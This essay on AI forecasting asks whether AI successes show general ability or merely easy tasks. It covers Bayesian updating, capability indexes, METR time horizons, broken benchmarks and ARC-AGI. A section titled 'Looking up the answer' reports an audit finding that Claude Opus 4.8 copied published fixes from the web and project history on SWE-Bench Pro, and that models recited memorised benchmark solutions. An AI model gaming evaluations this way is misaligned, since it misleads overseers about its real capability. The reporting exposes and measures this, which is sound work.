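Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, so Deep Blue's kind of search works poorly on it. Strong players judge many positions by feel, so Go seemed likely to need human intuition. MIRI lists it among the reasons researchers gave twenty years ago for thinking superintelligence was far off. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It combined search with neural networks that had learned to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. People were partly right about Go, because playing it well did take something like a feel for positions, but a machine could acquire that feel without acquiring any other ability.

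A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs some knowledge of the world to resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the test seemed to require an understanding of trophies and suitcases. Alexander recalls that in the 2010s several hard-headed AI scientists said a machine could never pass it without true understanding, and that one of the GPT models then passed it easily.

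Some of those scientists replied that the test sentences might have been in the model's training data. If so, the task would have been easy because the model could have memorised the answers. Alexander accepts that this may have been true at the time, but as far as he knows, nobody still claims that language models can't handle pronouns. A model can apparently learn enough about the world from predicting text to resolve them. People still dispute whether that counts as understanding trophies and suitcases.

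Conversation is the oldest of these tests. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine that could pass for a person in conversation should count as thinking. But in the 1960s a program called ELIZA fooled some people, largely by turning their own statements back into questions. A very simple program was enough to fool someone briefly, while a long, well-informed conversation required a very large neural network trained on a large share of everything people have written.

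Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, debated Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). In 2016, he had privately given deep learning, the training of large neural networks, an even chance of being the right approach to AGI. If it was, he expected AGI to come first through language. He was still surprised and confused when fluent models arrived, because he had expected that level of fluency to come with much more "actual understanding".

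Deep Blue clearly had little general ability, so its success proved that chess was easy. Nobody can tell how much general ability a language model has just by looking inside it, so the success of language models at conversation makes it more likely both that conversation was easy and that the models have considerable general ability.

Alexander tells this history from memory and names few of the scientists whose expectations he reports, so it is weak evidence about what most researchers believed. His list also leaves out the tasks that machines still can't do, which are more likely to be the hard ones. MIRI mentions a counterexample, which is that developers of self-driving cars have found it surprisingly hard to get rid of rare failures. The history therefore shows that people are bad at telling which tasks require general intelligence, but not that most tasks are easy for AI. A forecaster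 who has misjudged four tasks in a row should be less sure about the fifth. If she lowers her confidence that the fifth task needs high ability from 80% to 50%, a success should raise her estimate that the system has high ability only to 18%.

MIRI draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that, because AI has now met all of these challenges, the gap between current AI and superintelligence consists mostly of "intangibles", and it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years. This follows if the challenges were milestones toward superintelligence, but if they were merely easy, AI's success at them is much weaker evidence of how much progress is still needed. MIRI partly concedes this, because it expects the size of the remaining gap to stay unclear even as AI meets further challenges.

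### Demski's two scenarios

Demski partly accepted something like the missing update, and said in the debate that it was one reason he split his forecast into a shorter and a longer scenario. In the shorter one, no update is missing, because people were right to expect understanding and other abilities to accompany fluent conversation, and were wrong only to expect everything at once. The first aeroplanes and cars lacked most of what later ones had, and language models may be at the same stage.

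He describes the longer scenario in less detail. Presumably, by contrast, fluency in that scenario arrived without the other abilities because it never required them, so further progress in fluency won't produce them.

If the shorter scenario is right, the missing abilities should appear in later models without a fundamental change of method. Demski gave two examples of what was missing in 2025. A model could explain textbook category theory flawlessly, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, the proof usually looked plausible but assumed its conclusion. Newer models seemed to make such errors harder to spot instead of avoiding them.

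A little over a year later, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The shorter scenario predicts this kind of development, so anyone who relied on Demski's examples to argue for long timelines should give that scenario more weight. But Benson-Tilsen can apply the missing update again and argue that solving many open problems perhaps requires less general ability than mathematicians believed. Mathematics supplies many tasks with answers that a computer can check, and he thinks developers optimise for such tasks.

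That answer would fail only if the abilities models gained later included some that developers can't easily score. In a 2026 talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that compares AI models, listed some that were still weak. Models often failed to reject a question's false premise or to satisfy expert users, and they struggled with work whose quality is hard to specify. If those weaknesses disappeared without much targeted training, the comparison with early aeroplanes would look much stronger.

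Demski was surprised by how much language models achieved simply by being made bigger, so he now also doubts that AI progress needs deep, once-a-century insights. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post, another reader makes a similar argument based on how much ability each new idea has produced so far. The reader grants that the missing update weakens this argument but doesn't think it destroys it.

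That seems right but incomplete. If many of the tasks were easy, each idea produced less general ability than the results suggested, but probably still some. In the illustration, high ability still rose from 10% to 36%. Benson-Tilsen objects that "ability" here covers too many different things. A forecaster who counts everything a model can do and extends the total does not check whether the particular abilities needed for superintelligence have grown.

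### Moving the goalposts

People sometimes stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit called the AI effect. Critics suspect that the missing update is a respectable version of this habit. Demski worries that words such as "creativity" let people pick out whatever AI hasn't done yet and call it fundamental. He compares this to the "god of the gaps", crediting God with whatever science can't yet explain.

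Alexander offers three explanations for the AI effect and thinks there is some truth in all of them. People may have learned that intelligence is unexpectedly easy to imitate, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's view. They may be too proud to call a machine intelligent. Or intelligence may consist entirely of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search, statistics and pattern matching, so it no longer seems like intelligence once someone explains how it works.

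The last possibility is the most serious problem for the missing update, because it would mean that learning how a machine did a task always makes the task look easy, even if the machine is highly intelligent. "It's only pattern matching" would then have a likelihood ratio of one, because people would be equally likely to say it about a system with high ability and a system with low ability. A sceptic needs a better reason for thinking a task was easy, such as evidence that the system can't do other things that a person with the same skill could do. Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess shows that chess was easy, however dull or exciting its search method seemed.

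Bayes' rule can help separate a fair revision from an evasion. After a success, it is right to lower one's estimate of what the task required, but wrong to do only that. A sceptic who starts at 10% and is still at 10% after one success has made the opposite mistake to the man who jumped to certainty. After three successes on tasks with unrelated reasons for being easy, the sceptic should be at 93%. The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore fair against someone whose opinion of AI never rises, unless he can name a reason that would have made all the tasks easy.

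Benson-Tilsen's opinion did rise. He wrote in his original post that language models are scary and should somewhat shorten people's timelines. In the debate with Demski, he also set some tests in advance. For example, he predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts of their own that mathematicians found as interesting as human ones.

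He is less willing to accept benchmarks as tests of his view, because he thinks their tasks nearly always have to be short, uniform and easy to score. He may well be right, but this makes his view harder to refute, and critics can fairly ask which results would change his mind.

Setting a test in advance isn't enough if the test was chosen only because current AI fails it. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rejected any question that an AI could answer at the time. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that this explains why the leading models scored so badly when the exam came out in early 2025, with OpenAI's o1 at only 8%. The article argues that benchmarks measure performance at tasks rather than intelligence. Every model can fail a question one year because it concerns an obscure fact, and the question can become easy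 the next year because a model has learned that fact. A useful test needs an argument, made before any machine passes it, for why a system with low general ability couldn't pass.

### One system, many tasks

Deep Blue couldn't play Go, and AlphaGo couldn't hold a conversation. A single language model can now do fairly well at thousands of unrelated tasks, which seems hard to explain if it has little general ability. In 2024 Alexander thought one AI might already be able to do poetry, chess, mathematics and music, and admitted he could no longer keep track. Demski says language models would be extremely far from every other kind of AI on a scale from narrow to general.

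The table shows when this reply works. It gives the probability of high ability after one or more successes, under three assumptions about why the tasks might be easy. In the middle column, the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a single reason determines whether all the tasks are easy, and a 50% chance that the reasons are unrelated from task to task.

| Successes | Unrelated tasks | Even chance of a shared reason | Shared reason |
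|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 53% | 36% |

If the tasks are unrelated, a system with low ability would need so much luck to succeed at many of them that breadth soon becomes overwhelming evidence of high ability. But if the forecaster gives an even chance to a shared reason for success, no number of successes will take her above 53%, and a thousand are only slightly stronger evidence than three. To go higher, she has to find out whether the shared reason is real.

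Training data are the obvious candidate for a shared reason that models succeed at many different tasks. *Large language models are general but not that general* attributes the models' breadth to the public web, which covers a wide range of topics, and says they are far less general than people. Reinforcement learning may have added another shared reason, since it improves performance on tasks that a computer can check, whatever their subject. A contributor to *Current limitations of LLMs* pictures the models' successes as tiny islands of easily scored tasks in a vast ocean of tasks that people can do. Even successes at tasks that seem far apart could have the same origin.

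Success on a wide range of tasks is good evidence, then, if the tasks differ in whatever might have made them easy. Researchers can test separately for some of the things that make a task easy. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, the solver has to work out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Disguising the puzzle by changing the words but not the logic makes it much harder to rely on remembered examples. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post that was originally about whether language models were incapable of general reasoning, later added a result from o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model did much better than earlier ones on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, which the post treats as significant evidence of general reasoning.

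If models had succeeded only because they had seen the puzzle before, disguising it should have made them fail. Suppose this result, with others like it, reduces the forecaster's probability of a shared reason from 50% to 10%. The ceiling on her probability of high ability then rises from 53% to 85%. But she may not want to reduce the probability of a shared reason that much, because a disguised puzzle is still short and easy to score. The test is evidence against familiarity as the shared reason, but not against Benson-Tilsen's other candidates.

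### If AI research is easy too

So far the missing update has been a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it can also be a reason to expect it sooner. Suppose Benson-Tilsen is right that today's systems have little general ability and succeed because many tasks require less of it than people thought. If AI research is also easy in this way, a system with little general ability could do it and might produce a much more capable successor.

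Suppose an AI can automate AI research if it has high ability or if the research is easy, and a forecaster initially gives the first a 10% chance and the second a 20% chance. The probability that the AI can do the research is then 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. Now suppose it wins a programming contest. If the easiness of the research is unrelated to the easiness of the contest, the probability that it can do the research rises to 49%. If there is an even chance that both would be easy for the same reason, it rises to 74%. If they certainly would be, it rises to 100%, because any system that could win the contest could also do the research.

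All three figures are well above the 36% chance that the system has high ability. The more a sceptic attributes past successes to easy tasks, the more he needs a reason to think AI research is different.

The same point applies to milestones based on work rather than understanding. An AI passes the test for TED-AI if it could automate 95% of remote jobs. A system that did this through a huge collection of separate skills, each requiring little general ability, would pass, as would one with a mind like a person's.

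Demski makes the practical case for the reversal. AI companies concentrate on programming and on carrying out long series of actions, partly because they want to automate their own research. An AI that does this work needn't be creative to be useful, because it gives human researchers more time to be creative. He thinks AI research has long had too few people to turn ideas into working programs. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, researchers could quickly try every neglected idea in the field and learn sooner which kinds of idea work.

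He thinks even a system that only searched the published research and combined the best of it into good code might cause a rapid rise in capabilities. A failed attempt also need not stop researchers, since they can try again. He imagined a world in 2027 in which AI could reliably write programs and do routine mathematics but was not very creative. In that scenario, he gave a 30% chance that people would create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

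METR's findings at Anthropic give this argument some support. As Demski expected, AI seems to have sped up research considerably, even though it mostly helps people and can't yet lead the research itself.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research, but he distinguishes what AI companies do from the research that leads to AGI. He doubts that AI would speed up research of the second kind by more than about a factor of two. In his view, most researchers never have a deep enough idea, and giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He also thinks the companies mostly aren't looking for these ideas, so tripling the speed of their current work might bring AGI no closer. METR's result doesn't contradict him, because it measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve at what Anthropic already tests.

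In the comments on his post, he adds that the steps AI can't speed up will limit the gain. If programming is easy for AI and choosing a research direction is hard, further improvement at programming will eventually stop helping.

The crux is therefore whether AI research is mostly the easy kind of work. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes that Ord sees in discussions of AGI timelines, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing. A hill-climber makes a small change, keeps it if a score improves, and repeats. If AI research were only hill-climbing, it would consist of short, checkable steps, the kind of work at which AI has improved most. Wiblin (2026), writing about the same interview, reports that Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though Ord doesn't rule it out.

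AI research has more of this easy work than most sciences do. Researchers can run their experiments on computers, measure many of the results automatically and repeat them as often as they can pay for the chips. Those are good reasons to expect AI to take over much of the research, but they don't show that it would lead to superintelligence without a new idea that none of the scores would point to. If the forecaster accepts the 74% figure for automation but thinks the research has only a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence within a few years of being automated, the combined probability is about 30%. Evidence that more tasks are easy could raise the 74%, but it would do little to raise the 40%, which depends on how many ideas are still missing.

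## How to tell better systems from easier tasks

When one system succeeds at one task, a forecaster can't tell how much of the success comes from the system's ability and how much from the task being easy. Comparing many systems on many tasks tells her more. A test that weak old models also pass was probably easy, while a new model that passes several tests every older model failed is probably better than they are. Capability indexes express comparisons like these as numbers.

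### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The usual method is item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses it to build the ECI. The central formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how quickly the success rate climbs as ability rises. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch treats each benchmark as one test and uses the share of its tasks that a model solves as the probability of success.

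Suppose three models have taken some of three tests, and that *a* is 1 for all of them.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | Not run |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Model C | Not run | 80% | 50% |

If Test 1's difficulty is set at zero, Model A's ability is also zero, because A scores 50% on it. Model B scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so the formula puts B's ability 1.4 points above the test's difficulty (1.4 is the natural logarithm of 4). B scores 50% on Test 2, so that test's difficulty is 1.4. Model C scores 80% on Test 2, so its ability is 2.8, and it scores 50% on Test 3, so that test's difficulty is also 2.8. With these values, the formula gives exactly the two scores not yet used, A's 20% on Test 2 and B's 20% on Test 3.

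A and C can now be compared although neither has taken all the tests. The formula also predicts that C would score 94% on Test 1 and A would score 6% on Test 3. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of its table was empty.

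But the scores determine only the differences between the values. If you add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the formula predicts the same scores. One person could think all three models are brilliant and all three tests hard, another could think the models are mediocre and the tests easy, and the scores in the table would fit both views equally well. The index can show that Test 3 is harder than Test 1 but not whether either test is hard, so it can't solve the problem of the missing update.

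The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every *a* leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65.

### What a point on the index is worth

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) have the same difficulty in Epoch's data, 145.4, but very different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21 respectively.

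| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. The same models would therefore appear to improve much faster if judged by ARC-AGI alone than by WeirdML alone.

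Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this because the spacing between models comes from the choice of the logistic curve. The calculation assumes that the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark's scores. Without that assumption, the data show little more than the order of the models. Nobody has an independent measure of general ability to check the spacing against.

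The same essay raises a more practical worry about the apparent acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models do best. The essay's author calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply on average as older ones. If the newer tests favour the newer models' strengths, the index overstates those models' general ability. METR's time horizon could share the flaw, since METR also joined easy short tasks to harder, more discriminating ones, and its trend bends near the join. The agreement between the two measures may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The author calls the evidence for this problem far from conclusive, but it is a reason to put less weight on the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's AECI could be inflated in the same way if the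 company had added tests that suited its latest models.

An index is still more useful than a single score for detecting narrow improvements. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicted with the scores models got. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. Training a model on the answers to one test would likewise produce a higher score on that test than the formula predicted. But if a company trained a model on thousands of short, checkable tasks and all the benchmarks consisted of such tasks, the index would rise without any one score standing out.

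### Human working time as the measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula. Its *θ* is the logarithm of the model's horizon, and its *b* is the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete the task. But METR measures *b* by timing people, while Epoch infers it from AI models' scores. With METR's method, nobody can explain a model's success on eight-hour tasks by lowering the tasks' difficulty ratings afterwards.

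Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people assumes that longer tasks are also harder for AI. Second Thoughts noted that in spring 2025 the best models completed half of the software tasks that took people 50 minutes, but almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which often took people a few minutes. A test that combined the two would have shown no sensible relation between human time and AI success. METR's line is smooth partly because its tasks come from a few related fields.

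Hours are a strange measure of ability, though they look like a more natural unit than index points. The essay on y-axes gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The author suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case exponential growth in the horizon may reflect steady progress in ability. Ho and colleagues found a strong correlation between their ability estimates and the logarithm of the horizon, which fits this suggestion.

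A forecaster can still extrapolate the horizon to a date if she knows which horizon she needs, but the steepness of the curve doesn't show how fast AI is approaching superintelligence.

### Faulty tests and memorised answers

Both kinds of measure are reliable only if scores mean what they appear to mean. SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. For each bug, the model receives a description and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers screened out bad problems.

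OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that never guessed an unstated requirement could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, mostly because few fair problems were left to solve, but a forecaster might have taken this as a sign that AI programming was reaching a plateau.

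The audit also found an error in the other direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some human-written fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix.

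OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. When it came out, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, while most leading models scored over 70% on the older test, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%. Some of that rise was surely progress, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

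If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes have an innocent explanation. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. To pass other broken tasks, the model had to meet a requirement it had no fair way of knowing about.

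### Looking up the answer

A model can also find the answer during the test. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. According to the audit, in 57% of them the model found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it searched the project's history, which the test's designers had left in place, for the later change that fixed the bug.

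Jain then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor had no commercial reason to publish its own model's drop, which makes the study more credible.

The published figures for a related benchmark in several programming languages show how much of the gain from one model to the next came from a better system rather than easier tasks.

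| Conditions | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet and project history | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.8 points |
| Both sealed off | 76.1% | 82.0% | 6.0 points |

About 60% of the improvement disappeared. The newer model was better at programming but also at finding answers, and the open test's score combined the two.

A model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out itself. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and 63% of its successes, worth 55 points, used a fix it had looked up. When it could no longer look anything up, its score fell by only 14 points, so it apparently solved around three-quarters of those problems anyway. Some of these solutions may have come from memory, which no firewall can block. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks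 AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

Cheating matters for forecasts because it can grow with ability. In Jain's tests, the newest Claude models gained the most from looking things up, which makes the trend too steep. An equal gain for every model would have raised the scores without changing the slope. GPT models generally gained less, so a forecaster can't apply one correction to the whole industry.

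### Tasks that an AI can check for itself

An honest result can also come from an unusually favourable kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes software projects that would take a person months or years but need no new ideas and have results that are easy to check, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that on 1 March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on such projects.

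That is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Twenty times Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range. He had expected only about four times as long. He thinks horizons on typical work inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The same model's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, depending on the choice of tasks.

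The AI first writes a large set of tests for its program, then repeatedly changes the program and runs the tests until its budget runs out. It often makes poor decisions, but the tests expose most of the consequences and it can try again. Greenblatt spent an hour or two on instructions, then ran two such projects with software he had written to coordinate the AI. He judged that the AI did three to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going.

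Benson-Tilsen stresses that developers can train models on tasks that are easy to score. Greenblatt agrees that this helps, but thinks there is a much bigger gap between tasks an AI can check while it works and tasks that only its developers can check. If he is right, much of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from noticing and repairing mistakes during the job. That ability is useful, but it helps much less when nothing signals a mistake.

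Greenblatt still raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. This implies a likelihood ratio of a bit more than two for everything he had learned, including stronger new models and plans for larger training runs. He knew why the tasks were easy, but he had not expected AI to manage them so soon, and he thinks some AI research consists of similar tasks. For instance, companies could have AI write fast versions of experiments that researchers have specified exactly. Most of their current research isn't like that, because it needs expensive experiments or good judgement. He thinks models have quite bad judgement in many areas and that it is improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

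### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist preparation

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the most persistent attempt to separate ability from preparation. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 in a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that has practised chess for a million games may be very skilled without being at all intelligent.

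Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that Chollet considered basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry and counting. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

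The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved around 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did badly for years, regardless of size. During a 2024 contest with more than $1 million in prizes, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Within weeks of the contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a different hidden set of puzzles.

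Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3 had shown intelligence or ARC-AGI was a limited test of it. The organisers leaned towards the first explanation. They said that o3 succeeded because it could reason at length about a new problem, which earlier language models could not, and that their benchmark was the only one at the time to detect the change.

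ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, using a small model under tight limits. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI series, lists higher scores for commercial systems: 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, at $30 a puzzle.

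The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that companies could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles might cover the possible rules so densely that the hidden test puzzles would no longer be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened to both earlier versions of ARC-AGI, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in a test that never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours, correctly translated the numbers in the grids into the colours that ARC-AGI uses. This shows that the model's training data included ARC-AGI puzzles, but not how much this raised its score.

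### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Only 25 of the games are public and 110 are private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The designers also rejected levels that a player pressing buttons at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

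The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is roughly

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Testers stop the AI at about five times the human number. Because of the squaring, scores change very sharply near human level. An AI that completes every level would go from 4% to 100% by cutting its actions from five times the human number to the same number.

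The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean a typical person can finish them all.

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. The foundation wrote then that machines capable of efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were still "well outside our reach". In September, less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

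The two figures come from the same model run with different software around it, which testers call a harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in this second harness even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result in the standard one. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

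The right score to use depends on the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the standard harness, so the improvement between the two models is from 7.8% to 62.7%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's launch coverage wrongly compared 7.8% with 99.9%. For a comparison with people, 99.9% seems fairer, because human players remember their recent thoughts, and a test that removes a model's access to its own partly measures how well it writes notes.

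The second harness didn't contain advice about the games either. The foundation had seen that such advice helps only where it applies. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and built a harness that used what they had learned. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. With its more helpful harness, by contrast, Astra got an almost perfect total score on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

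Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is the most informative part of the result because it contradicts a specific prediction about what AI would find hard. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to win.

The score doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on invented games resembling the public ones. Such practice would explain less of this score than it did of the puzzle scores, since the private games use mostly different mechanics, but it could still help because games without instructions are a recognisable type of task. A forecaster should raise both her estimate of Astra's general ability and her probability that exploring a small, closed world is easier for AI than the games' designers thought.

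| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 54% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The shrinking lifetimes are weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem. The first version may have lasted so long partly because it offered little prize money before 2024 (only $20,000 in the 2020 contest). The third version's scoring is so steep that a moderate gain in efficiency produces a huge gain in score.

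The foundation calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. By its own account, it had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. But it also describes its benchmarks as measuring the gap that remains between AI and people, and designs a new one whenever AI closes the old gap. The series will therefore always have a current version that AI fails, so we learn little from the next failure about how close AI is to AGI. We can learn more from the foundation's predictions about particular obstacles, the last of which proved wrong within half a year.

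### Tests that would settle more

A test best distinguishes better systems from easier tasks when a system with little general ability would almost certainly fail it. If such a system would pass 80% of the time because the answers are online, a success has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25.

The obvious first step is to test systems on tasks they haven't seen. This is expensive because problems taken from public sources come with their solutions, so someone has to write new ones. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a programming benchmark whose tasks were chosen by hand by the software's maintainers. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, claims that FrontierCode wrongly passes or fails 81% fewer attempts than other leading benchmarks. No independent group has confirmed this figure, and better grading alone can't show whether a task needs general ability.

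Predicting the difficulty beforehand would help more, because it stops people from calling a task easy only after a machine has done it. With an index, researchers could estimate from a model's other scores how it should do on a new test, publish the estimate and then run the test. A single score far above the prediction would suggest leaked answers or special training. Ho and colleagues warn that the index tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, as with ARC-AGI-3 at 0.5%, it is hard to tell whether a test is slightly too hard or far too hard.

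Work without an automatic grader is harder to use as evidence because people have to judge it. OpenAI now reports results on GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole piece of work. Greenblatt's trials are cruder but more revealing, because he gave similar AI systems several kinds of work and estimated how long a person would have needed to make the same progress.

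| Kind of work | Estimated human time for what the AI achieved |
|---|---|
| Large software projects, cheap to check | 3 to 12 months |
| Fairly straightforward AI safety research, requiring some judgement | A day to a few weeks |
| Improving an already well-optimised AI method, cheap to check but requiring ideas | A few days to just over a week |

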